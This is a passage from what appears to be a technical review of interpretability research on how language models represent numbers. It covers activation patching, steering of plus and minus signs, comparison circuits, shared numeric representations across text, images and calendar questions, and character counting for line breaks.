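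Liu tested only two models at 7 to 8 billion parameters, and both copied an added wrong number less often than the smaller models did. Qwen2.5-7B copied it 9.5 per cent of the time, and Llama-3.1-8B at most about 32 per cent. Both still relied on finding the correct answer in the text, which accounted for 94 and 80 percentage points of their accuracy, respectively. Because the correct answer was still in the text when Liu added the wrong one, the larger models may just be better at choosing which number to copy. However, Llama-3.1-8B gained 20 points from having correct intermediate steps, while the 1B model gained almost nothing.

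### Patches that work through the text

Every token a model writes becomes part of its input, so an intermediate result can be stored in a hidden vector or in the text. If a patch changes b from 5 to 4 in the prompt's activations but the text already contains "b=5", the model can use the 5 from the text, making the patch appear to fail. If a patch makes the model write "b=4", the final answer will change even if the 4 reaches later steps only through the text. The activation at a written "5" also contains the identity of that token, so patching it is much like editing the text.

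In *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States*, Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas (2026) patched activations from written reasoning into the last position of a prompt that asked for only the answer. Without a patch, Llama 3.1 8B solved 8.7 per cent of GSM8K problems and Qwen 2.5 7B solved 19.8 per cent. For more than 99 per cent of the problems, at least one patch led to the right answer.

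That figure counts a problem as solved if any of a large number of patches works, and the model could keep writing after each one. In Llama, patches from verbs succeeded 42 per cent of the time and patches from the results of calculations 19 per cent, whereas patches from results should work best if the patches transferred results. Patches from the first quarter of the reasoning also did better than patches from the last quarter. Patches from words often made the model write out its reasoning after all, while patches from numbers tended to produce a short, wrong answer. Many of the successful patches therefore seem to have restarted the reasoning in text.

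Some models learn to reason in hidden steps without writing text, which removes this problem. *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (2026) tested small models of this kind on a three-step polynomial task. In most runs, the intermediate results became readable one after another, and patching each input had its strongest effect at about the step that used it. In some runs, only the last result became readable.

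### Steering plus and minus signs

Another way to keep the text from interfering is to hold it fixed and measure only the next token. *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (Agarwal, Tariq and Rajbhar, 2026) does this for solutions that fail because of a single sign error. Calculating the determinant of a 4×4 grid of numbers requires alternating plus and minus signs. In one case, Qwen-2.5-72B wrote a minus where a plus belonged, did everything else correctly, and got 323 instead of 83.

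The experimenters replayed such solutions up to the sign and converted the residual stream into token scores after each layer. They tested five models with 14 to 72 billion parameters on determinants and on integration by parts, a calculus technique that introduces a minus sign each time it is applied. In every model and task, the written sign's lead in score was largest in the last quarter of the layers for at least 70 per cent of the errors. Correct signs also formed late, except when Gemma computed determinants.

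They then subtracted a "minus" direction at a few of these late layers. For determinants, the strongest dose changed this share of the signs:

| Model | Wrong minus signs | Correct minus signs | Correct plus signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 39% | 59% | 10% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 34% | 63% | 79% |
| Phi-4-14B | 3% | 1% | 4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 35% | 95% | 0% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 28% | 42% | 0% |

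A random direction of the same size changed only one of 923 minus signs across both tasks, so the steering direction controls the sign. But in the four models that responded, steering changed a larger share of correct minus signs than of wrong ones. In Llama and Qwen, it affected both correct and wrong minus signs but didn't change correct plus signs. Results were better for integration by parts in Qwen, where steering changed 37 per cent of the wrong minus signs and none of the correct ones.

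Phi-4 hardly responded to steering, although 97 per cent of its determinant errors peaked late, the highest share of the five models. About 15 of its layers contribute to the sign, and the sign it writes leads by a wide margin. Agarwal and colleagues also suggest that steering works better on layers that always push towards minus than on layers that reinforce whichever sign is ahead. Their results don't fit this well, because Llama, the clearest case of reinforcement, responded more strongly than Qwen, the clearest case of a fixed push towards minus.

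Replacing the activation just before a wrong sign with the average activation from correct solutions repaired almost no errors. The reverse swap, from errors into correct solutions, broke 79 of 107 correct signs in Mistral-Small-24B.

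## Comparing numbers and quantities

To decide which of two numbers is larger, a model needs their sizes, but it doesn't need to compute a carry or the digits of a result. A rough representation of magnitude, such as the linear one that Zhu and colleagues probed, may be enough unless the numbers are close. Researchers have also located the intermediate results of comparisons more successfully than the carry.

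### A price and two bounds

Wu and colleagues told Alpaca to say yes only if an item's price was between two bounds, such as 2.50 and 7.50 dollars, and then gave it a price. All amounts were between 0.00 and 9.99 dollars, and the bounds were 2.50 to 7.50 dollars apart, because Alpaca made too many mistakes outside those limits. It answered 85 per cent of the questions correctly.

They tested four algorithms, each with a different intermediate variable. The table gives the highest interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) at any layer and position, and the approximate score with a random rotation.

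| Algorithm | Intermediate variable | Best IIA | Random rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower bound | whether the price is above the lower bound | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Both bounds | the same, and whether the price is below the upper bound | 0.86 | 0.50 |
| Midpoint | the middle of the range, from which the algorithm measures the price's distance | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Whole range | both bounds together, as one interval | 0.72 | 0.60 |

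All four algorithms always answer correctly, so only an intervention can distinguish them. Take a base input with the range 2.50 to 7.50 and a price of 1.50, and a source input with the range 3.50 to 8.50 and a price of 9.50. The right answer to both is no, because the first price is too low and the second too high. Copying one variable from the source into the base should have these effects:

| Copied from the source | What follows in the base | Answer |
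|---|---|---|
| "Above the lower bound" (true) | 1.50 is also below 7.50, so it passes both checks | yes |
| "Below the upper bound" (false) | the price fails both checks | no |
| Midpoint (6.00) | 1.50 is 4.50 away, more than half the width of the range (2.50) | no |
| Whole range (3.50 to 8.50) | 1.50 lies outside it | no |
| The finished answer (no) | nothing changes | no |

An answer of yes therefore can't come from copying the source's answer, and only the lower-bound check predicts it.

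Wu and colleagues searched seven layers with Boundless DAS, which learns the size of the subspace as well as its directions. The boundary checks aligned best at layer 10, just after the price. Alignment scores dropped at the next few tokens and rose again at the last position in later layers. They infer that Alpaca finishes both checks near the price and later copies the results to the last position. Since the bounds come before the price in the prompt, attention can combine all three amounts there.

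The alignment also worked on changed prompts. The lower-bound subspace, trained only on the range 5.49 to 8.49, had an IIA of 0.94 on that range and 0.95 on the range 2.51 to 5.51. A subspace that only encoded whether the price exceeded 5.49 would have failed on the second range. For the two-bound algorithm, IIA fell only from 0.86 to 0.83 when irrelevant sentences such as "Kiwis fly in their dreams" preceded the instruction, and it fell by the same amount when Alpaca had to answer "True" or "False" instead of "Yes" or "No". With the new answer words, the alignment weakened mainly in the last layers at the final position, where the model produces its output.

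Even on questions that Alpaca got wrong, the best IIA was 0.71. This suggests that the model often performs the same checks when it fails, though perhaps less accurately.

### Later years in GPT-2

GPT-2 Small could not add in Mueller and colleagues' benchmark, but it can favour larger numbers when completing a range of years. In *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023) gave the model sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" and measured the probabilities of the next two digits. On average, the model gave years after the start year a total probability 81.7 percentage points higher than all other years combined.

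The researchers used path patching to find the components responsible. This method replaces the signal along one route through the network and leaves the other routes unchanged. When the original start year ended in 32, they took the replacement signal from the same sentence with a start year ending in 01. A component that normally promotes years after 32 then promotes years after 01, including wrong answers such as 17.

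The resulting circuit has seven attention heads in layers 5 to 9 and the MLPs in layers 8 to 11, the model's last four layers. The heads attend to the 32 and raise its score at the last position, which gives the MLPs there the start year. The MLPs in layers 9 and 10 raise the scores of all later years. The layer 11 MLP raises the scores of roughly the next 50, which fits the length of most wars, and the layer 8 MLP affects the output mainly through the other three. When only the circuit received the original sentence and everything else received the 01 version, the difference in probability was still 72.7 points. With the two inputs swapped, it was −36.6 points.

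No single neuron can make this comparison, because each one always promotes the same set of years. Together, the ten most important neurons in layer 10 roughly compute "greater than". This resembles the range rules that Nikankin and colleagues later found in Llama-3-8B.

The same circuit handles sentences about prices that range "from $1732 to $17", but it also becomes active when the correct number is smaller. If a prompt gives 1732 as the year a war ended and GPT-2 has to predict the year it started, it still predicts later years. For "1732 is smaller than 17", GPT-2 doesn't use the circuit and repeats 32. So GPT-2 doesn't seem to compute a general comparison that it can use in either direction.

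It is also unclear whether the circuit uses an ordered magnitude code. The activations entering the MLPs are ordered by start year, but removing linearly readable year information from the heads' outputs reduced the probability difference only to 64.7 points. Hanna and colleagues place the mechanism between memorization and general arithmetic because the MLPs could have memorized which years follow each start year.

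### Numbers that are not in the prompt

To answer a question such as "Was Cristiano born before Messi?", a model has to recall two birth years and compare them. El-Shangiti, Hiraoka and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Numerical Reasoning*, found directions for birth years, death years and latitudes in the activations of Llama 3 8B. They pushed the activation at the second name along the relevant direction. For birth and death years, this changed the model's answer more often than a random push did, but only in roughly the first half of the layers. For latitudes, the advantage was small, and the model was right only 56 per cent of the time even without a push.

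The birth-year result also held in Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B, but El-Shangiti and colleagues counted any changed answer as an effect. They did not check whether a push towards later years produced the answer that a later birth year implies. An interchange intervention with the expected answer predicted in advance would be a stricter test.

### Metres and centimetres

Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, asked Qwen3 and Olmo 3 models questions such as "Which is larger, 110 cm or 1.2 m?" The correct answer depends on the sign of the margin

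$$M=(\log_{10} r_1-\log_{10} r_2)+(\log_{10} s_1-\log_{10} s_2),$$

where $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the numbers and $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the sizes of their units. In this example, the difference between the numbers is 1.96 and the difference between the units is −2. The margin is −0.04, so 1.2 m is slightly larger.

To compare two lengths in different units, a model could convert both to metres and compare, for example, 1.10 with 1.2. It could also compare the numbers and the units separately, then combine the results. In all the models tested, accuracy was high when the lengths were far apart and fell sharply when they were almost equal, where the differences in number and unit nearly cancel out.

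To see which account fits the mistakes, Sasaki and colleagues trained simple linear models to predict how strongly Qwen3-4B-Base preferred the first length. The table shows how much of the variation they explained ($R^2$), for all problems and for those with a margin of at most 0.2 in either direction:

| Information given to the linear model | All problems | Close problems |
|---|---|---|
| All rough cues about numbers and units | 0.886 | 0.687 |
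| Only which number and which unit is larger | 0.817 | 0.763 |
| The exact number and unit differences | 0.712 | 0.063 |
| Both lengths on a common scale | 0.692 | 0.035 |
| The margin | 0.690 | 0.022 |

The near-zero values in the last column are weaker evidence against exact conversion than they seem. A straight line fitted to margins that span many powers of ten predicts almost the same preference at −0.1 as at 0.1, so the margin would score near zero on close problems even if Qwen always chose the larger length with equal confidence.

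The value of 0.763 is more informative. When two lengths in different metric units are nearly equal, the larger number always belongs to the smaller unit. Knowing which number is larger then gives almost no help in finding the correct answer, but it does help to predict Qwen's preference.

The causal test used distributed alignment search (DAS) to find one subspace for the number difference and another for the unit difference, and filled each from a separate source input. For example:

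| Input | Number difference | Unit difference | Larger length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base: 5 m or 40 cm | −0.90 | 2 | first |
| Source for the numbers: 3 m or 2 m | 0.18 | 0 | first |
| Source for the units: 900 cm or 2 m | 2.65 | −2 | first |
| Base after both swaps | 0.18 | −2 | second |

The predicted answer is 40 cm, although the first length is larger in all three original questions. At the last token of the second unit, IIA was about 0.88 in layer 8 and 0.92 to 0.96 in layer 20, depending on the random seed. Chance is 0.5. Searches for both lengths on a common scale, or for the four original numbers and unit sizes, also scored above chance, but lower than this search in every reported layer.

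These interventions are evidence that numbers and units are compared separately, but they don't show that the comparisons are heuristic, because the hypothesized algorithm adds two exact differences and so always gives the right answer. The evidence for heuristics comes from Qwen's mistakes and from the linear models. When a reasoning version of Qwen3-4B could write out its steps, it often converted the units.

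### Comparisons that models can't state

A model can also answer a comparison incorrectly when a probe can easily decode the correct answer from its activations. *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* tests questions that mix notations, such as "Which is larger, 5.7 × 10² or 580?" The models answered after seeing one worked example, and linear probes decoded the comparison from the activations at the last token of the question. The last two columns show the models' answers after fine-tuning on such questions, the first with ordinary fine-tuning and the second with an extra reward for making the comparison readable by a probe.

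| Model | Stated answer | Probe | Fine-tuned | Fine-tuned with probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 50.0% | 96.4% | 95.7% | 99.3% |
| Llama-2-7B | 50.8% | 98.4% | 94.4% | 94.6% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 53.4% | 93.5% | 87.8% | 90.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 55.1% | 94.8% | 96.4% | 95.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 57.8% | 95.6% | 86.7% | 89.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 64.2% | 97.4% | 84.1% | 95.2% |
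| Qwen3-8B | 70.0% | 98.9% | 96.2% | 99.0% |

Comparing the first two columns is not quite fair, because the probes were trained on 8,000 solved problems and the models' prompts contained only one. Llama-2-7B always chose the number in the position that held the right answer in the example, even after the experimenters reversed the example. Its score of about 50 per cent therefore reflects a failure to identify the task as much as a failure to compare numbers. Fine-tuning on the same 8,000 problems closed most of the gap.

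The probe may also do some of the comparing, since it could subtract one magnitude from the other. But in four of the seven models, the comparison probe did much better than comparing two separately probed magnitudes, which suggests that these models compute the comparison themselves. The magnitude readings are also less precise in natural text. In Mistral-7B, their median error was 19 per cent in scientific papers, compared with 2.3 per cent in the artificial questions.

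The extra reward raised average accuracy from 91.6 to 94.8 per cent, although Llama-3.1's fell slightly. The paper treats this as evidence that better internal representations cause better answers. But the training changed weights throughout each model, and the researchers did not intervene on any activation while a model was answering. The original models may never have used the comparison that the probes found.

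### Why comparisons align better than carries

A carry and the check "the price is above the lower bound" each have two possible values, but they affect the output differently. Changing the result of the boundary check only has to turn a no into a yes, while removing a carry has to turn 42 into 32 and 91 into 81, leaving the ones digit unchanged. Subspace search might therefore find comparisons more easily than carries only because the required change in output is simpler.

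An easier target also makes it easier to score well by chance, so the next table corrects for that. The last column gives each search's gain over the baseline as a share of the gap between the baseline and a perfect score. For the carry, the scores come from Mueller and colleagues, and the baseline is 25 per cent, the estimated score for a patch with no effect.

| Variable | Model | IIA | Baseline | Distance covered |
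|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number and unit differences, layer 20 | Qwen3-4B | 0.92–0.96 | 0.50 | 83–91% |
| Lower bound | Alpaca | 0.90 | 0.50 | 80% |
| Both bounds | Alpaca | 0.86 | 0.50 | 72% |
| Carry | Llama-3.1 8B | 0.65 | 0.25 | 53% |
| Whole range | Alpaca | 0.72 | 0.60 | 30% |
| Midpoint | Alpaca | 0.70 | 0.60 | 25% |
| Carry | Gemma-2 2B | 0.35 | 0.25 | 13% |

The results for comparisons are still better, and the figure for Llama's carry is inflated because copying the tens digit would account for much of it. But having to change only a yes or no can't fully explain the better results, since the midpoint and whole-range searches had the same easier target and did poorly. Success also doesn't require a variable with only two values, since the differences between numbers and units in Qwen can take many.

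In the carry experiments, Sutter and colleagues' linear map could shift Llama-3.1's sums by a chosen amount, even though the evidence was against the model using a carry variable. A simpler explanation for the difference in scores is that Alpaca and Qwen use the comparison variables, while Llama makes little use of a separate carry.

A yes-or-no target increases the risk of a false positive. A parasite feature, which connects two directions that the model uses independently, needs only one direction that pushes the answer towards yes. The search in Alpaca also succeeded when the answers were "True" and "False", so a direct push towards the word "Yes" is unlikely, but a more general push towards agreement could have worked with both pairs of answers. A search could test for this by trying to make an irrelevant property control the answer, such as whether the last digit of the price is even.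 Neither Wu and colleagues nor Sasaki and colleagues report such a control.

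## Representations shared across numerals, words, languages and operations

The prompts "8+6=", "eight plus six is" and "What month is six months after August?" can all be answered by adding 8 and 6. A model could turn "8", "eight" and "August" into the same internal quantity, or learn a separate method for each format. The same two possibilities exist for the French word "huit" and a picture of the digit 8.

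A probe trained on numerals may also work on number words, and a single neuron may respond similarly to "8" and "eight", but this evidence is only correlational. Patching activations between formats is a stronger test. If an activation from the question about August makes the model answer 14 when given an unrelated sum, later layers must be able to use the calendar result as an ordinary number.

### Neurons that respond to "17" and "seventeen"

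In *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) recorded MLP neurons in 17 models with 0.6 to 72 billion parameters while the models read sentences of the form "The number is 17", with numbers from 1 to 40. Every model had neurons whose activation depended strongly on the number. Some rose or fell steadily as the number increased, and others had a bell-shaped response that peaked at a particular number.

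The mix of response shapes depended on how the researchers searched for neurons. When they ranked neurons by linear correlation with the number, they found only neurons whose responses rose or fell steadily, because a curve that peaks in the middle has a low linear correlation. When they used a criterion that also allowed for curvature, they found neurons with bell-shaped responses in every model, though these were rare or absent among the 30 best-tuned neurons in most Qwen models.

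Wu, Zhao and Chen compared how the bell-shaped neurons respond to digits and to spelled-out numbers. In the Llama, Phi and Mistral models, the two response curves had an average correlation of about 0.6 to 0.7. But the curves of randomly chosen neurons in these models also correlated at 0.30 to 0.51, so much of the similarity does not come from special tuning to numbers. Word frequency might explain some of this similarity, since "2" and "two" are both much more common than "37" and "thirty-seven". In Qwen models, the correlation ranged from 0.01 to 0.64.

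This evidence is purely correlational. The same study also gives a reason to be cautious about single neurons. Clamping the neurons most selective for other concepts made the text worse but didn't make the model start writing about those concepts.

### Prose in three languages, code and formulas

In *Beyond Language*, Yuan and Su (2026) looked for representations shared across languages and notations in five models with 1.6 to 8 billion parameters. They wrote examples of 18 kinds of reasoning, such as finding a greatest common divisor or applying a rule of logic, in English, Chinese and French prose, Python code, mathematical notation and structured steps. In Mistral-7B, a probe trained on one form correctly classified the kind of reasoning in another form up to 60 per cent of the time, compared with 5.6 per cent for guessing.

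They also found a 10-dimensional subspace that separates the kinds of reasoning, and patched it between two forms of the same example. This preserved 90 to 96 per cent of the model's output, compared with 44 to 56 per cent when they patched the full vector. This result alone doesn't show that the model uses the subspace, because a patch that had no effect on later layers would preserve the output perfectly. But removing the subspace disrupted the output, so the model does use it for something.

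These tests examine a shared type of reasoning rather than the value of a number, so they are only indirect evidence about whether "eight" and "huit" share a representation. French would allow a sharper test, because some of its number words are not plainly base ten. The word for 92, "quatre-vingt-douze", literally means "four-twenty-twelve". Researchers could patch the model's representation of this word from a French prompt into the English sum "ninety plus five", replacing "ninety". An answer of 97 would mean that the model had converted the French word into a quantity that English sums can use. An answer built from 4, 20 or 12 would suggest that the patched position still held the parts of the word.

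### Months on a circle, sums in base ten

*Arithmetic in the Wild* describes an earlier finding by Engels and colleagues that language models arrange weekdays and months on circles. On the month circle, neighbouring months are 30 degrees apart and January follows December. This arrangement seems well suited to calendar questions, such as which month is six months after August. August is at 240 degrees, and adding six months, or 180 degrees, gives 420 degrees, which is the same position as February at 60 degrees.

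*Arithmetic in the Wild* concludes that Llama-3.1-8B doesn't work this way when answering questions about months, weekdays and the 24-hour clock. To find the month six months after August, the model adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 into February.

The model's mistakes suggest that it does not add months by rotating a circle. Rotation should be equally easy from January and from November, but with offsets of up to 24 months, Llama got every question right when the sum was at most 12 and only 55 per cent right when it had to continue past December. The circle for the answer also appears only after the calculation, which takes place in the MLP of layer 18, as in plain addition. Probes find the month circle at the word "August" across layers, but they find a circle for the answer at the last position only from about layers 22 to 25. Just before the layer 18 MLP, the researchers could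 swap either the month or the offset at the last position with an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) above 93 per cent. Just after it, the IIA for the starting month was about 80 points lower, and they could swap the result instead.

### Patches between sums and calendar questions

To test whether the result at layer 18 is an ordinary sum, the researchers patched the combined subspace for sums and calendar answers. In one direction, they inserted the activation from "6+8=" into a question about months. The model should then answer February, the 14th month counting from January, whatever the question was. Patches of this type produced the predicted month, weekday or hour at least 40 per cent of the time in each task. For months, they succeeded about as often as the model answers such questions correctly without a patch.

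The researchers also patched in the other direction, from calendar questions into plain sums. The activation from "six months after August" should make the model answer 14 (6 + 8) to any sum. For month questions, more than 60 per cent of patches gave the predicted number or that number plus 100. The researchers suggest that answers such as 114 appear because calendar questions never require a hundreds digit, so the patched activation doesn't specify one. None of the patches made the model answer with a month.

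These patches can distinguish a sum from a position on the month circle. "One month after February" and "seven months after August" both lead to March, so they would share a point on the circle, but their sums are 3 and 15. Patching them into an addition prompt gave different numbers. For questions that Llama gets wrong, such as "twenty months after October", the patches still revealed the correct sum (30 in this example) in 63 per cent of cases. Many errors therefore arise when the model converts a sum into a month.

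The calendar questions spell out the offset ("six"), while the sums use digits, so the patches also connect number words with numerals. But the patches exchange only results, so they don't show that "August" and "8" had the same representation before the addition.

The weekday results are harder to interpret because weekdays have no standard numbering. Patches from weekday questions into sums gave numbers 4 higher than the researchers expected with Monday as 1, so they treated Monday as 5 when they patched from sums into weekday questions. Because they chose that numbering after seeing the first results, the weekday result is less of a prediction than the month result. In a separate experiment, they set the angles of the sum's circles directly, and the results fitted best with Saturday as 0, which they could not explain. The two numberings may be compatible, because that experiment changed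 only the circles with periods 2, 5 and 10, which cannot distinguish 0 from 10, and Saturday is 10 if Monday is 5.

### The same neurons for sums, months, weekdays and hours

The 28 neurons in layer 18 that write most of the sum in plain addition also contribute to answering calendar questions. The researchers found 16 neurons that write mainly into the result subspace for months, 15 for weekdays and 26 for hours, and all but one of these were among the 28. The next table shows the effects of setting the 28 neurons to zero and, separately, of setting every other neuron in the same MLP to zero. The calendar questions here have offsets of at most one cycle.

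| Task | Normal accuracy | Without the 28 neurons | With only the 28 neurons | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 91.8% | 40.8% | 89.8% | 14.3% |
| Months | 81.3% | 36.8% | 77.8% | 8.3% |
| Hours | 93.1% | 50.7% | 80.6% | 4.2% |
| Plain addition | 94.6% | 24.1% | 86.4% | 0.5% |

Removing the neurons also lowered accuracy when the researchers reworded the questions, for example to ask when a flight leaves. Even without these neurons, accuracy stayed well above chance, so the model can't depend on them alone.

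Correlational evidence from the neurons' activations suggests that the operands also share a representation. One neuron with period 10 responds the same way to seven hours after 06:00, seven months after June and seventeen hours after 16:00. A neuron always reads the same directions in the residual stream, so June and 06:00 must have similar representations along those directions.

Calendar questions also show more clearly how the neurons combine two numbers. In plain addition the neurons don't separate the operands, but on questions about hours, 17 of the 28 mostly read the starting hour through one input and the offset through the other, then multiply the two readings. For one neuron with period 5, the first reading is high when the hour is a multiple of 5, and the second is high when the offset is 1 more than a multiple of 5. Two other neurons track whether the sum is odd or even. Switching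 off only these two made the model give more probability to neighbouring months with the wrong parity.

The study covers only one model and only questions that count forwards. It does not explain how Llama converts 14 into February. Surprisingly, the model does worse on bare-number questions like "What is (6+8) mod 12?" than on the corresponding questions about months.

### From text to images

In *Beyond the Readout*, Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues (2026) gave Google's Gemma 4 12B addition and subtraction problems, either as text or as an image of the printed expression. For example, 17+35 and 91−39 both equal 52, and each can appear in either format, so there are four ways to reach 52. All answers were between 0 and 99, and the model had to give them without writing out any steps.

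For each of the four conditions, distributed alignment search (DAS) found a 22-dimensional subspace at the last position after layer 43 of 48. Swapping this subspace between two prompts of the same kind made the model write the other prompt's complete answer in 69 to 86 per cent of cases.

They first tested whether text and images use the same directions by using directions learned from text to swap activations between two image prompts. They scored the result on a scale where a random subspace gets 0 and the directions learned from images get 100 per cent. The average was 53.2 per cent when the text and images had the same operation, so the two sets of directions partly overlap.

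The numbers might still have the same arrangement in both formats, turned in a different direction. To test this, Juan and colleagues measured the change in the text subspace between a base prompt and a source prompt, for example from 17+14 to 17+35. They then translated this change into the image subspace and added it to the activation for the picture of 17+14:

$$h'_{\text{image}}=h_{\text{image}}+\alpha\,R_{\text{image}}\,Q\,R_{\text{text}}^{\top}\,(h^{s}_{\text{text}}-h^{b}_{\text{text}}).$$

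The columns of $R_{\text{text}}$ and $R_{\text{image}}$ are the directions of the two subspaces, $Q$ is a rotation (it may include a reflection), and $\alpha$ scales every direction equally. If the translation works, the model should answer 52 to an image of 17+14. The researchers fitted $Q$ and $\alpha$ on some expressions and tested them on others:

| Connection between text and images | Share of the full effect |
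|---|---|
| Same directions | 53.2% |
| Scaling only | 0.6% |
| Rotation only | 71.8% |
| Rotation and scaling | 91.4% |
| Any linear map | 96.3% |

A random rotation had almost no effect, with or without scaling. A rotation with one scale factor preserves relative distances, so it can work this well only if numbers have a similar arrangement in both formats. But the experimenters supplied the rotation, so the result doesn't show that the model can translate between the formats itself. This is a weaker kind of sharing than in Llama-3.1-8B, where patches between months and sums worked without a fitted rotation.

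By layer 43, the model has already computed the result and is about to output it, so the experiment doesn't show whether a picture of an 8 and a typed "8" become the same operand in earlier layers.

### The next digit and the number behind it

Gemma writes 52 as two tokens, so at the last position it is about to write a 5. The subspaces might look alike only because all four conditions lead to the same digit tokens. To check, Juan and colleagues split each subspace into nine directions that affect the scores of the ten digits directly and 13 that don't. They then combined parts from two numbers with the same first digit and let the model write its answer:

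| Nine digit directions from | Other 13 directions from | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 52 | 52 | 52 in 79.9% of cases |
| 52 | 57 | 57 in 69.2% of cases |
| 52 | an unrelated number | 57 in 8.9% of cases |

In the second row, the first digit was still 5 almost every time. The 13 directions therefore hold information about the rest of the number, which the model uses one step later, when it attends to the earlier position.

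The researchers made these swaps within each condition. The evidence that text, images and operations share the 13 directions comes from comparing their geometry. The researchers fitted a rotation on 80 of the possible results, then used it to match numbers across conditions among the 20 results they had left out. They matched the same number 75.5 per cent of the time, compared with 38.3 per cent using random directions that don't affect the digit scores. This shows that the arrangement is similar across conditions, but not that a patch limited to the 13 directions would work from one condition to another.

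When Gemma only had to repeat a number ("Repeat this number: 43 ="), its activations were arranged in much the same way along these directions. The researchers therefore describe the shared state as the identity of a number that the model is preparing to write, whether or not it calculated that number.

When the main tests were repeated in Ministral-3-14B, subspaces of 32 dimensions controlled the complete answer in only 30 to 40 per cent of cases. Changing the part that doesn't affect the current digit redirected the next digit 39 per cent of the time, compared with 5 per cent when both parts came from the same number.

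The models may not all represent numbers in the same way. The 11 directions closest to the periodic circles accounted for about 84 per cent of the subspace's effect on the answer in Llama-3.1-8B, but only about 23 per cent in Gemma. Interventions on the circles alone therefore miss most of the subspace's effect in Gemma.

### Addition, subtraction and multiplication

Changing the operation matters less in Gemma than changing the format. Within text or within images, directions learned from either addition or subtraction achieved on average 77.3 per cent of the full effect on the other operation, without any rotation. When both format and operation changed, a fitted rotation with scaling reached 80.7 per cent. Combining one rotation for the format with another for the operation reached 79.9 per cent, so the two changes are nearly independent. As with the formats, these results concern how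 Gemma stores finished answers, and it could still calculate sums and differences by different methods.

Multiplication fits the pattern less well. Juan and colleagues left it out of the main comparison because its results were harder to control and their representation changed more from layer to layer. Probes could narrow down the size of a product before they could identify it exactly. The researchers also looked for the intermediate results of written multiplication. In 47×6, for example, 7×6=42 gives the last digit, 2, and a carry of 4. Then 4×6+4=28 gives the remaining digits of the answer, 282.

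In one test, they swapped the tens part between products with the same last two digits. Swaps in the late layers changed the tens part almost perfectly but produced the complete expected answer much less often. These pairs can't show that Gemma stores the tens part separately. If 47×6=282 is the base and 26×7=182 is the source, replacing the tens part 28 with 18 should give 182. That is also the source's whole answer, so a patch that copied the finished product would give the same result.

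## Character counts and line position on curved manifolds

Some of the numbers a model needs never appear in its prompt. For example, emails, source code and scanned court rulings often have lines of a fixed maximum width, and to predict where such a line breaks, a model must track how many characters are already on it. Unlike a person, who can see how much room is left, the model receives only tokens, which are not labelled with their lengths.

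Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks in fixed-width text. They removed the line breaks from ordinary prose and rewrapped it at widths from 15 to 150 characters. The text doesn't state the width, so the model has to infer it from earlier lines. By the third line, Haiku assigned high probability to line breaks in the right places at every width.

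Take a text with a width of 50, in which the current line has 44 characters and the next word, with the space before it, needs 8:

| Quantity | How it follows | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Character count | lengths of all tokens since the last line break | 44 |
| Line width | lengths of earlier lines | 50 |
| Characters remaining | width minus count | 6 |
| Length of the next word | the word the model is about to write | 8 |
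| Decision | break if the word is longer than the remaining space | break |

A word that needed only 5 characters would fit and bring the line to 49.

Gurnee and colleagues first looked for such quantities with probes and patching but made little progress. They had not yet separated the count from the width and were looking for each quantity along a single direction. They then used Ameisen and colleagues' method to trace single predictions, and the features in the resulting graph pointed to the quantities in the table.

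### Adding up token lengths

The embedding of a token contains information about its length, and attention heads in the first two layers combine these lengths into a count. A head can't simply add them, because its attention weights always sum to 1 and its output is therefore a weighted average. Gurnee and colleagues describe a simple construction that avoids the problem. The head gives a fixed share $\alpha$ of its attention to each of the $n$ tokens since the last line break and the rest to the line break itself, which contributes nothing. If a token of length $\ell_t$ contributes $\ell_t$ times a fixed vector $u$, the output is

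$$(1-\alpha n)\cdot 0+\alpha\sum_{t=1}^{n}\ell_t\,u=\alpha\,(\ell_1+\dots+\ell_n)\,u.$$

With $\alpha=1/20$ and ten tokens that total 44 characters, the output is $2.2\,u$, and each further character adds $0.05\,u$. This works for lines of up to 20 tokens, because 20 tokens use all of the head's attention.

The heads in Haiku are less exact and specialize in different parts of the line. For about four tokens, one first-layer head attends only to the line break and contributes an estimate of 5 to 20 characters. It then spreads its attention over the preceding tokens, and its default estimate becomes about 40 characters, or eight tokens of average length. This estimate is lower when the tokens are short and higher when they are long. Other heads make the same switch at other points in the line. The combined output of five first-layer heads predicts the count with an $R^2$ of 0.93, and eleven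 heads from the first two layers reach 0.97. The attention heads affect the representation of the count four times as much as the MLPs do.

### Why the count follows a curve

When Gurnee and colleagues averaged the activations for each character count from 1 to 150, the averages formed a twisting curve. This curve is a one-dimensional manifold, because a single number, the count, specifies each point on it. Six principal components capture 95 per cent of the variation between the averages. Despite the curvature, a linear probe reads the count after the second layer with an $R^2$ of 0.985.

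Ten features cover the curve. Each is active over a range of counts, such as 35 to 55 or 45 to 65, and the ranges widen as the count grows. Two or three features are active at a time, and combining their directions reproduces the curve closely. Feature dictionaries of different sizes divided the curve in much the same way, so the ranges are not specific to one dictionary.

A curve that bends back and forth in a few dimensions can represent 150 counts and keep neighbours apart without long vectors. A straight line would need very long vectors for high counts, because neighbouring counts have to be further apart than the noise in the activations. Transformers also rescale vectors before using them, which removes most differences in length. A separate direction for every count would use up 150 dimensions.

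Circles show how this works. Suppose that the counts form a closed ring, so that 1 follows 150. On a single circle of period 150, neighbouring counts are 2.4 degrees apart. Adding circles with periods of 75 and 50, and shrinking all three so that the vectors keep the same length, moves neighbours about 2.2 times as far apart. The cosine similarity of two counts that differ by $d$ is then

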